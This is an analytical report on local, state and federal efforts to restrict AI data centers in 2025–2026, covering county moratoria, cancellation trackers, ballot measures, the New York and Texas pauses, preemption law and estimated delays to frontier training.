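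Of the 445 counties that adopted a restriction, 256 had no data center project on record. Another 147 had a project by the month of their first restriction. In the remaining 42, the project came later or its date was unclear. Counties with a project were still more likely to adopt a restriction (27 percent) than counties without a project (10 percent).

Officials who restricted data centers before any were proposed locally were often reacting to a project nearby. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota, Data Center Watch reported. The council in Harpersville, Alabama, acted after developers approached nearby towns. Independence County, Arkansas, banned new data centers through 2031 because of its limited water supply. Such restrictions rule out sites before developers choose them, so they don't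 appear in counts of blocked projects.

Miklian also tested whether opposition groups spread restrictions from one county to another. When a county adopted a restriction, neighboring counties that shared an opposition group with it seemed more likely to adopt one within three months. But the estimate is based on only five adoptions, and the data are compatible with no effect.

The evidence on timing is stronger, and it suggests that officials tend to act soon after a project is announced, if they act at all. In any given month, about one county in 1,000 adopted its first restriction. The monthly rate was 1.76 percentage points higher in the six months beginning with the month of the announcement, and at most half a point higher after that.

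Whether early restrictions stop construction is much less certain. Miklian used the 898 projects with a known county and announcement month. By October 2026, developers had started construction on 388 of them and canceled 95, and the other 415 were still waiting. Construction had started on 18 of the 110 projects in counties that adopted a restriction within six months of the announcement, and on 370 of the other 788.

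That is 16 percent compared with 47 percent, but the gap is partly due to timing. Developers had announced 86 of the 110 projects in 2026, so those projects had ten months at most to break ground, while 472 of the other 788 had been public for at least a year. A data center announced in July 2026 would probably not have been under construction by October even in a county that welcomed it. When Miklian compared projects announced in the same month and adjusted for their size, the gap shrank from 31 percentage points to 7.9.

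The 95 percent interval around that estimate runs from 16.75 points fewer construction starts to 1.99 points more, so the results are compatible with a substantial effect, a slight one or none. The interval is wide because the group is small, at 110 projects, and only 15 of them had a full year of follow-up.

The study matches projects to restrictions by county, which may also hide part of the effect. A city's moratorium has no force in the rest of the county, yet the study treats every project there as restricted. It also counts the Nebius project as restricted, although Independence expressly exempted it. Leaving that project out raises the estimated gap to 8.8 points, but the interval still includes zero.

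Other problems could make restrictions look more effective than they are. A project without financing or power may fail whatever the county does. Developers canceled 24 of the 110 restricted projects, but ten of those cancellations came before the restriction and six came in the same month, so only eight clearly followed it. Of the 18 restricted projects under construction, two started before the restriction and one after it, and Miklian could not find a starting month for the other 15.

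Restricted projects were less likely to have started construction where the sources recorded no opposition in the county before its first restriction. Miklian had expected the opposite, that restrictions would work best where residents had organized first. Construction had started on one of the 39 projects without recorded earlier opposition, compared with 17 of the 71 with it. After the same adjustments, projects in the first group were 20.2 points less likely to have started than unrestricted ones, while those in the second were only 1.4 points less likely. The interval for the difference between the two groups runs from 6.7 to 31.1 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

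Miklian suggests that a permit application often gives residents something definite to fight, but can also put the project beyond the reach of a moratorium on new applications. If so, protest is most common where it is already too late, and the outcomes of opposed projects don't show that protest is useless or harmful. The cancellations fit this explanation. Developers gave up on 14 of the 71 projects with recorded opposition (20%) and 10 of the 39 without it (26%). The main difference between the groups is that a larger share of the projects without recorded opposition were still waiting to start, as one would expect if they were at an earlier stage.

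Some opposition may also have gone unrecorded. Counties without recorded opposition tended to have less local media, so even a crowded meeting there could easily have gone unreported. The existing records are unreliable too. When language models checked 100 entries from one tracker against excerpts from their sources, they found that the excerpts fully confirmed the named opposition group in only seven entries and partly confirmed it in ten.

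More local news seemed to help residents find out about projects in time. By the month a project first appeared in the records, journalists had covered it in 60 percent of counties with at least three news outlets and 40 percent of counties with fewer. But counties with and without coverage adopted restrictions at nearly the same rate over the next five months (11 of 82 with coverage and 10 of 82 without).

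Miklian concludes that residents can stop a data center, with qualifications, and that they do better when they act before a project arrives or within six months of its announcement. Common sense and permit law both support acting early, but the construction figures don't yet prove that it works better. Another year or two of data could settle the question, because most of the restricted projects will have started or been abandoned by then.

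### What counts as a blocked project

Headlines about stopped data centers often lump together delays, denials, withdrawals and cancellations. A delayed project eventually goes ahead. If officials vote to deny a project, the developer can sue or apply again. A developer that withdraws its application may return with a better offer or try another county. A cancellation should mean that the developer has given up on the project, but nobody can be sure without following it for a long time.

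Data Center Watch, which belongs to the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, publishes the most widely quoted figures on investment disrupted by local opposition. The figures combine blocked projects with delayed ones. Its *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* gives two totals for 2025, $152 billion and $156 billion. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) found that opponents disrupted nearly as much investment in the first quarter of 2026 as in all of 2025. The quarterly total fell by almost half in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

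Two other trackers count only projects that developers or governments have ended. One comes from Relae, a climate solutions company. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) and *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) report its figures. The other is in *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (Heatmap News, 2026).

| Tracker | Reported by | Period | What it counts | Projects | Announced value |
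|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | Fortune | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | At least 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | TechSpot | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae | McLaren | July–September 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | Heatmap News | July–September 2026 | Canceled | Not given | About $130 billion |
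| Heatmap Pro | Heatmap News | January–September 2026 | Canceled | Not given | At least $260 billion |

An early Data Center Watch report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, found that over two years opponents had blocked projects worth $18 billion and delayed projects worth $46 billion, so delays made up nearly three-quarters of the total. The proportion may have been similar in early 2026. Fortune put outright cancellations in the first quarter at more than 20, compared with the 75 projects Data Center Watch listed as blocked or delayed.

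Of Relae's 16 canceled projects, local governments formally denied seven and ruled out four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Relae's total for the same quarter of 2025 was seven. Its earlier report, *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026), published under the company's former name, Carbon Direct, counted six cancellations in 2024 and 25 in 2025. The trackers show a steep rise in cancellations since 2024, but their counts differ. Heatmap's figure for the third quarter of 2026 is twice Relae's.

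The dollar figures are hard to interpret. Heatmap notes that only about 60 percent of projects disclose a value, so its total probably understates announced investment. But announcements can greatly exaggerate what a developer would have built. SemiAnalysis warns that newer developers like to announce enormous campuses for publicity, sometimes before ordering the equipment that takes longest to arrive. One of its examples is Data City, a 5-gigawatt campus of which only 300 megawatts were due to open in 2026.

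Heatmap compares its $260 billion total for canceled projects with the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expect to spend on data centers and AI in 2026, which makes the cancellations equal to about a third of that spending. This comparison exaggerates the loss, because developers would have spent the $260 billion over several years and most of the projects were at an early stage.

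Projects also run late for reasons other than opposition. Up to half of the data centers due to open worldwide in 2026 could be late, with shortages of power and grid equipment among the main reasons, according to Axios's account of a report by the research firm Sightline Climate. Latitude Media (2026) reported from the same research that 26 percent of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late. A count of projects delayed by opposition may therefore include some that a shortage of transformers alone would have delayed for as long.

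Heatmap estimates that about half of the projects that met a local backlash in 2026 ended in cancellation. In Miklian's construction sample, developers had canceled only 11 percent of projects, counting cancellations for any reason. The two figures are compatible because Miklian's sample includes many projects that nobody fought, and older projects from before the surge in opposition. The chance that a newly announced project will fail probably lies between the two figures, and nearer to Heatmap's in places where opponents are already organized.

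None of these trackers shows how much of the canceled capacity developers build elsewhere. Measuring that would require following each developer to its next site, which Miklian says researchers still have to do. Until they do, it is unclear whether the $260 billion in cancellations represents a serious loss of capacity or a costly relocation. How much the cancellations delay frontier training also depends on how much is built elsewhere.

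### The votes of November 3, 2026

Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers in the November 2026 elections, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven (Trapnell, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota (Mahoney, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, 2026).

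Miklian counts 42 questions in only eight states, and the industry lost all of them. The list therefore can't include Harwood, which the industry won. CNBC lists 40 industry defeats, so Miklian must include at least two that CNBC does not.

Miklian's 42 questions come from 39 jurisdictions, and Ballotpedia's 41 come from 38, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Voters Weigh 41 Local Measures That Could Limit Data Center Growth* (2026). Both lists have three more questions than places, so counting each question on a ballot separately, as Miklian's study does with the four rezonings Wilmington, Ohio, voted on, can't explain its higher total.

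More likely, the lists use different criteria. Miklian looked for questions specifically about data centers. The tracker in Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) also includes voter-approval requirements written to stop a data center, advisory questions, and agreements with developers, so a borderline measure can appear on one list and not another. Miklian's statement that voters rejected every data center proposal on ballots across the country is therefore too strong, but a single exception hardly changes the result.

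Support for the restrictive side in Miklian's 42 contests ranged from 60.1 to 88.3 percent, with a median of 77.2 percent. Of the 38 places whose 2024 presidential results Miklian could match, 29 had backed Donald Trump. The restrictive side received 79.7 percent of the vote in Trenton, Ohio, where Trump won 77 percent of the two-party vote, and 82.4 percent in Granville, Ohio, where Kamala Harris won 64.7 percent.

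These majorities are larger than most polls would predict, probably because the places that voted were not typical. Mahoney reported that more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, so opponents there were organized enough to collect signatures. A town where most people welcomed a data center, or had never thought about one, would have no reason to hold a vote.

Ten of Miklian's 42 questions were advisory, including seven on whether to endorse development. Of the 32 binding questions, all 26 that proposed bans, moratoria or conditions on developers passed, and all six that proposed permitting or supporting particular arrangements failed. Those six included the four Wilmington rezonings, which were the most direct refusals because they denied developers the zoning they needed.

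Many of the Ohio measures were meant to last. They amended city and village charters, which work like local constitutions, so a later council can't repeal them by an ordinary vote. Conserve Ohio, a group that campaigns against very large data centers, backed charter amendments in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned all data centers. Some towns were responding to existing proposals, and others acted as a precaution after watching their neighbors.

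Before the election, EconoTimes reported that the measure in Sunbury threatened a $2 billion project Amazon was planning. As in Birmingham, whether a new ban can stop such a project depends on what rights the company had acquired before the rules changed.

By mid-November 2026, voters had decided 47 data center measures that year and had taken the restrictive side in 46 (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). Voters have also begun to challenge the financing of projects. Clarksville, Arkansas, scheduled a vote for December 1 on whether to uphold up to $55 billion in bonds that its council had approved in July for a data center. Rejecting the bonds would not prohibit construction. Residents who fail to stop a project can also try to recall the officials who approved it, and *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) lists recall elections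 that grew out of these disputes. A recall may come too late to stop that project, but it gives the next board a strong reason to reject others.

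## Statewide pauses and the struggle over who decides

A developer turned away by one county can try the next, but one turned away by a whole state has to find another state with land, spare electricity and officials who want the project. The governors of New York and Texas ordered statewide pauses less than three weeks apart in the summer of 2026. Maine's legislature had passed one earlier that year, but the governor vetoed it.

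| Measure | Legal instrument | Smallest data center covered | Main exemptions | Length | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine, early 2026 | Bill (LD 307) barring permits | 20 megawatts | None for a project with strong local support | Until November 2027 | Vetoed |
| New York, June 4 | Bill pausing state permits | 20 megawatts | Manufacturing, research, education and medical facilities; projects under construction | One year | Passed both houses; veto expected |
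| New York, July 14 | Executive order to the environmental agency | 50 megawatts | The same kinds of facility; applications already complete | Until a state study is finished | In force |
| Texas, August 3 | Governor's letter to the grid operator and electricity regulator | 75 megawatts | Large power users other than data centers and cryptocurrency mines | Until the grid operator has checked the projects | Findings due December 10 |
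| Texas, September 21 | Governor's letter to the environmental agency | None stated | None stated | Until the grid operator finishes its review | Ended in mid-November |

### New York: a pause without an end date

Large data centers often need permits from New York's Department of Environmental Conservation, such as those covering exhaust from their generators. In Executive Order 62, Governor Kathy Hochul told the department to set aside applications from data centers of 50 megawatts or more, unless it had already declared them complete. The order does not affect local permits, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), so a town can still approve a project that can't get its state permit. The order also has no exception for construction already under way, so a company expanding a half-built campus may have to wait if the expansion needs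 a new state permit.

The order sets no fixed deadline for ending the pause, as Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out. The often-repeated figure of up to a year is Hochul's estimate. The pause ends when the Department of Public Service completes a study of how data centers affect the grid, water, air and nearby communities. The department must first take public comments and hold a hearing.

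New York has done something like this before. In 2008 it held back permits for large-scale fracking while officials studied the effects. The study took until 2015, and the state then banned the practice. Hochul seems to want a different outcome, since she said in May that she didn't want to be "inhospitable" to a growing industry. Still, developers can't be sure of getting permits again in July 2027.

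In May, Governor Hochul had ruled out "a flat-out moratorium" (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*). The legislature passed one anyway on June 4, by 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*). Hochul ordered a pause six weeks later, and it became a centerpiece of her reelection campaign. Her order exempted projects between 20 and 50 megawatts, which the bill would have stopped. The Rockland County Business Journal expected her to veto the bill now that she had her own pause.

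New York had 30 applications pending, and data centers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts to its grid. In Texas, all pending connection requests totaled about 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record peak demand, and data centers accounted for about 90 percent of the new requests, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Many of these projects will never be built, but a refusal by Texas would still affect far more construction than one by New York.

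### What Texas stopped, and what resumed in November

Most of Texas has its own electricity grid. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs it, and the state's Public Utility Commission supervises ERCOT. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott, who had called Texas "the epicenter of AI development" nine months earlier, told both bodies to audit every data center seeking a grid connection before letting any more go forward.

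Observers disagreed about whether Governor Abbott's directive halted data center development. E&E News' *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* described it as "essentially stopping all data center project development" until the audit was done. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) said it was not a moratorium.

The grid operator's account is closer to the second view. ERCOT stopped giving data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more the final approval to switch on, according to its *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026). This held up 17 projects that had finished every other step and were due to connect by the end of 2026. Their combined peak demand would reach 6,608 megawatts over five years. But on August 20 the commission allowed ERCOT to keep sorting and studying other projects while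 it checked them, so those due to connect in 2027 could keep their place in the schedule. Data centers between 25 and 75 megawatts could keep connecting as before. In April, 157 data centers and cryptocurrency mines of that size were waiting to connect, with a total demand of about 8,766 megawatts.

In the first part of the audit, ERCOT checks whether projects are real by looking for evidence such as control of the site, signed construction contracts, equipment orders and financial security. It expected to examine 250 to 300 projects, representing about 200 gigawatts. Any project that fails or doesn't respond will lose its place in the current round of grid studies. In the second part, ERCOT asks developers about tax breaks, electricity and water use, ownership, and measures to limit noise and traffic.

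The second part covers what residents complain about but has little force. Regulators conceded at a legislative hearing on August 19 that they had no explicit authority over these community impacts and would rely on voluntary statements from developers, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). If a developer said its cooling system would strain a town's water supply, ERCOT would have no clear power to refuse the connection for that reason.

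This may be why the industry took the audit calmly. Cobler (2026), in *Data center audit lacks specifics*, reported that industry leaders were promoting it while policy watchers doubted it would curb growth much. Within a week of the directive, more operators had publicly committed to Abbott's standards (Patel, 2026, *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards*). Pillsbury thinks well-funded projects may benefit, because the checks could remove speculative rivals from the queue.

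On September 21, Abbott issued a potentially stricter order, telling the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality not to issue permits to data center projects until they had completed the state's audits. A data center that generates all its own electricity may not need ERCOT's approval, but its gas turbines need an air permit, so this order could cover projects that the first one missed.

The agency did not fully carry out Abbott's pause at first. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) reported that two campaign groups, FracTracker Alliance and Public Citizen, had found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order. The agency said it had suspended the permits. It then shut down its automated filing system and made applicants submit paper forms for staff to review.

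Abbott lost reelection on November 3 to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had called for a moratorium in July. Ten days later his office told the environmental agency that ERCOT had finished collecting information about community impacts, and the agency resumed reviewing permits, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). By then 93 percent of the 465 projects surveyed had responded. ERCOT had not published the responses, and Public Citizen called on the agency's commissioners to resign for issuing permits without showing affected communities the results.

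The audit therefore had no published conclusions in early December. ERCOT was due to file its reports on December 10, and the utility commission planned to discuss them a week later. The November decision restarted only environmental permits. ERCOT had said in August that it would withhold final grid approval from large data centers until it finished checking projects, so the 17 were probably still waiting for it.

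### Governor-elect Hinojosa's pledge

Hinojosa promised an "immediate moratorium" on new data center permits until the Texas Legislature passes protections for residents. Bickerton (2026), in *Texas hits brakes on data centers — and Elon Musk’s plans*, lists what she wants the laws to contain:

- proof that households won't pay more for electricity or water
- an end to all subsidies for data center companies
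- water contracts that become unenforceable if they threaten a community's supply
- skilled, licensed union labor
- no nondisclosure agreements
- a say for Texans in whether and how data centers come to their communities

About a quarter of the country's planned AI construction is in Texas, according to a CNN figure that Bickerton cites, so Hinojosa's promise will probably matter more to the industry than any other state official's in 2026. She also had public opinion behind her. In a University of Texas poll in August, 57 percent of registered voters opposed a data center in their community and 30 percent supported one. But her pledge covers only new permits, so campuses that already have permits could keep building.

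She takes office on January 19, 2027, a week after the legislature convenes. Its regular session lasts at most 140 days and the next one is in 2029, although she can call special sessions. If legislators give her what she wants, the moratorium could end by summer. If they refuse, she will have to choose between extending it for a long time and settling for less.

She may also have trouble imposing it. Abbott appointed the current utility and environmental commissioners, who serve staggered six-year terms, and a Texas governor can't dismiss a predecessor's appointees. The commissioners followed the instructions in Abbott's letters, though not always promptly, and they might be slower to follow hers. Developers could also sue over any permit an agency withheld without a legal basis.

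### Maine and Loudoun County

Maine's LD 307 would have been the first statewide data center moratorium. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt one project with strong community support, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). The veto stood, so New York became the first state to adopt one. Local control helped the industry in this case, because one community's support for its data center gave the governor a reason to reject the statewide pause. Supporters of a new bill could meet her objection by exempting that project, but other towns would then have reason to ask for exemptions too.

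Loudoun County, Virginia, has the world's largest concentration of data centers, so its decisions matter more to the industry than those of some states. In March 2025 its supervisors ended by-right approval, so a new data center now generally needs a public hearing and a vote. This gives opponents a permanent way to try to block projects.

A pause is legally harder to impose in Virginia than in many other states, because counties have only the powers the state gives them. In 1975 the Virginia Supreme Court struck down Fairfax County's temporary freeze on development plans. A pause in neighboring Loudoun is therefore more likely to survive in court if it covers only requests for new zoning or special permission. If it also held up plans that existing zoning allows, it would look much like the Fairfax freeze.

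### Charging developers more

A moratorium stops a project no matter how much its owner is willing to pay. Legislators and regulators are also considering measures that would let projects go ahead but make them more expensive.

The most direct of these make data centers pay for the grid equipment they need. Suppose a utility spends $200 million on lines and a substation for one data center and plans to recover the money from all its customers over 30 years. If the data center closes after ten years, households will keep paying for equipment that hardly anyone uses. The utility can avoid this by charging the data center up front or requiring a long contract with minimum payments. In her order, Hochul told New York's Department of Public Service to consider up-front payments from data centers and an insurance pool to cover the risk.

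Ohio already has such a rule. Since 2025, new large data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio have had to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Requests to connect then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Many of the projects that dropped out were probably speculative, because a developer with a customer and financing has little to fear from a minimum payment. The whole $200 million in the invented example would be only a little over 1 percent of the cost of a $16 billion project like the one in Saline Township.

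Ending tax exemptions could cost developers more. Texas exempts qualifying data centers from its 6.25 percent state sales tax, which saves an owner $625 million on $10 billion of servers, and those servers will need replacing within several years. Holland & Knight reported that a senior member of the Texas House committee that oversees energy is planning a bill to repeal the exemption and expects it to pass. Hochul has talked with legislators about ending New York's exemption. But more than 30 states offer similar exemptions, so a state that acts alone may lose projects to its neighbors.

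A third approach is to require or encourage data centers to supply their own power. This spares other customers the cost of new power plants, but the quickest source is usually gas, which pollutes the air nearby and may anger neighbors more than higher bills would. Residents of Memphis feared that turbines at a data center owned by Elon Musk's xAI would worsen the health of a community that already had a high cancer risk, and the civil rights group NAACP sued. Texans who fought data centers in 2026 also objected to pollution from new gas generators.

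Texas has also tried to protect the grid without requiring companies to build power plants. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, requires users of 75 megawatts or more to make disclosures and to cut their use when electricity is scarce, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. These cuts lower the risk of blackouts but don't settle who pays for new power lines.

Of these measures, making companies pay for grid upgrades best addresses the common complaint about electricity bills while letting construction continue. The upgrades cost little compared with the chips. Repealing tax exemptions answers people who resent subsidizing some of the world's richest companies, but it won't lower anyone's electricity bill. Neither measure limits water use, noise or secrecy, and neither gives residents a vote.

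Most of Hinojosa's conditions raise the cost of building or require companies to disclose more. Only the demand for a local say would clearly preserve a power to reject data centers. If legislators pass everything except that demand, Texas will probably get nearly as many data centers, at a higher cost. Companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year can absorb higher charges much more easily than they can replace a lost site.

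Voluntary promises are a weaker version of the same idea. Some technology companies have pledged to cover the costs they impose on the grid, but Brookings argues that the public needs enforceable protection. One bill on the subject, the Ratepayer Protection Act, had advanced in the US House by July.

### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York have proposed a national moratorium. Their bill covers data centers with a peak load above 20 megawatts that use either high-performance server racks or liquid cooling. Those features are typical of AI computing, so the definition probably excludes many sites that only store files or run websites. The bill also covers facilities used to develop or operate AI models at scale.

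The federal bill's moratorium would last until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law that "ensures the safety and prosperity of the American people", while the pauses in New York and Texas depend on studies of electricity, water and local effects. Without that law, construction would stay frozen even if every data center paid its full costs and used no fresh water.

The sponsors would be using the buildings as leverage. Companies that now benefit when Congress fails to agree on AI rules would lose money until it agreed, which would give them a strong reason to support a law. But the condition for ending the moratorium is vague, and people could disagree for years about whether a particular law ensures safety and prosperity. A later Congress could also repeal the moratorium.

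The bill is very unlikely to pass soon. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and unfinished bills expire with it, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. In July, Brookings found little support for the bill, especially among Republicans and among Democrats who worry about falling behind China. The bill would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, and then either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto. His administration has promoted faster permits for data centers.

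A moratorium has some prominent supporters and may gain more because of the election. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that handles energy, has called for a national moratorium, and he would probably chair the committee if Democrats controlled the House. Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, has backed one in her own state. A Newsweek analysis that Bickerton cites found that members of Congress who supported data centers were more likely to lose in November than those who opposed them. That may reflect a bad year for Republicans as much as data centers, but members worried about their seats may act before the cause is clear. Voting for a ratepayer bill would carry much less political risk for them than voting for a national freeze.

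### Who could overrule a local refusal

Local governments get their zoning powers from the state, which can usually take them back. Preemption, in which a higher level of government removes a lower one's power to decide, has already overturned local bans on another unpopular industry. In 2014 voters in Denton, Texas, banned fracking inside the city. Within months the legislature passed a law taking away cities' power to ban fracking, and Governor Abbott signed it.

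The charter amendments that Ohio voters passed in November 2026 may be vulnerable in the same way, because the state constitution doesn't let cities enforce land-use rules that conflict with general state laws. In 2015 the Ohio Supreme Court stopped the city of Munroe Falls from using local ordinances to block an oil and gas well that the state had approved. No comparable law gives Ohio control over where data centers go, so for now the legislature is a greater threat to the bans than the courts are.

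New York's highest court ruled the opposite way in 2014, allowing towns to ban fracking because state law did not clearly forbid such bans. A legislature that wants to override local bans may therefore have to vote openly to do so. That vote would be politically riskier with data centers than it was with gas, because many Texans earned royalties from drilling, while few own land that a data center company wants to buy. Abbott overrode one city's fracking ban in 2015, but he ordered data center pauses in 2026 while running for reelection.

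One less conspicuous method is for a state to move decisions about large projects to its own board. A 2023 Michigan law does this for wind and solar farms when local rules are too restrictive. Legislators could present such a law as setting uniform standards for noise and water, and some residents might welcome it, but it would still take away the rezoning vote, where residents have the most influence.

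The federal government can offer its own land for AI data centers, and in July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. County zoning generally has little force on federal property, so a county board may not get a vote on the project. State environmental rules are harder to avoid. In 1987 the US Supreme Court held that California could require a permit from a company mining in a national forest. A state that withholds environmental permits, as New York has done, might therefore still hold up a private data center on federal land. The data center would also need electricity, and state regulators could have authority over power lines from outside the site.

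The federal government has so far put more effort into overriding state rules on AI than into overriding local decisions about data centers. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and asked advisers to draft a federal law that would replace many of those laws. He told the advisers not to propose overriding state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms.

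Congress could change that without taking over zoning altogether. A 1996 law on cell towers leaves decisions with local governments but forbids them to ban mobile service, or to reject a tower over fears about radio emissions if it meets federal limits. A similar law for data centers could let counties regulate noise and setbacks but not ban data centers outright. Like the Sanders bill, it would need 60 votes in the Senate, and many of the senators it needs come from states where voters have just rejected data centers.

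## How much blocked data centers delay frontier training

A blocked data center delays the next frontier model only if the company training that model ends up with less compute. Often it won't, because most of the world's AI chips are used for work other than training frontier models, and a developer that loses one site can usually look for space at another.

### Who uses the world's AI compute

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, measures compute in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. A newer chip that does twice as many calculations per second counts as two H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s had been sold by the end of 2025. Around 16 million of these were probably running, and the rest were awaiting installation.

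Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute five leading American developers use for research, training and inference. SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's xAI under its new owner.

| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
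| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five had about 38 percent of the running chips, or about half if installation takes longer than Epoch AI assumes and only 12 million were running. The ranges are wide because developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch often has to infer them from a company's power capacity or spending (*AI Chip Users*, 2026).

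The remaining chips run smaller developers' models, generate images and video, and are used in biology and robotics. Many run the systems that select which posts and advertisements people see. Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and outside analysts thought that around half of its chips were running such systems earlier that year.

OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Final training runs use only a small part of the research compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which 9.6 percent went to the final runs for models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

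Two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final training runs took about 12 percent of that spending at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

If OpenAI's 2024 ratio still held in 2025, final training runs took about 5 percent of its compute, or half of 1 percent of the world's. A single run is also small compared with a leading developer's total compute. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train. An H100 can do about 10^15 calculations per second, and training might achieve 30 percent of that. At that speed, Anthropic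 could finish such a run in about three days with all the chips it had in December 2025, or in a month with a tenth of them.

A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more compute. Even so, a shortage of compute is unlikely to stop a leading developer from completing a final training run, and more likely to reduce the experiments that come before it.

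### The campuses that host frontier training

Masley estimated that there were maybe a dozen frontier training campuses and knew of none that opponents had blocked. He thinks companies often build them far from large numbers of people who might object. He gives Colossus, xAI's complex in Memphis, as an exception.

A photograph in Goldman (2026), *Anthropic’s SpaceX compute deal comes as AI data center backlash grows*, shows opponents of Colossus rallying outside a Memphis high school in April 2025, before a public meeting on the gas turbines that xAI wanted to use, but the campus kept running. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* cites the January 2026 news that xAI would build a $20 billion data center across the state line in Mississippi. Epoch AI reported that Anthropic agreed that spring to rent all of the first Memphis building and part of the second for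 up to $15 billion a year. The first building alone has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, a quarter of the compute Anthropic had been using a few months earlier.

The deal shows how quickly a rich developer can replace missing compute without building anything. It also shows how concentrated a developer's compute can be. Colossus held about 90% of xAI's chips at the end of 2025. An Amazon campus in Indiana held around 40% of Anthropic's compute, equivalent to about 500,000 H100s. Opponents would struggle to close a campus that is already running, but blocking an expansion at one of these sites could hurt a single company far more than the industry.

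### Converting lost compute into lost time

Suppose the world's compute grows at a continuous rate *r*, so that after *t* years it has multiplied by *e^(rt)*. Opponents then permanently remove a fraction *f* of it, and what remains keeps growing at the same rate. The industry will reach any given level later than it otherwise would have, by a delay *d* that satisfies

*(1 − f) × e^(r(t + d)) = e^(rt)*

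Dividing both sides by *e^(rt)* and taking logarithms gives

*d = −ln(1 − f) / r*

The delay is short when growth is fast, because new construction soon replaces the capacity that opponents blocked. The total stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026. At that rate, *r* is ln 3, or about 1.1, and losing 5 percent of compute delays training by 17 days. If developers rebuild nine-tenths of the lost capacity elsewhere at once, the net loss is 0.5 percent and the delay is less than two days. If compute grew 3.3-fold a year instead, the delays would be about 16 days and a day and a half.

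| Yearly growth in compute | 0.5% lost | 5% lost | 25% lost | 50% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3 days | 27 days | 5 months | 12 months |
| Threefold (world, 2025) | 2 days | 17 days | 3 months | 8 months |
| Fourfold (OpenAI, 2024 and 2025) | 1 day | 13 days | 2.5 months | 6 months |

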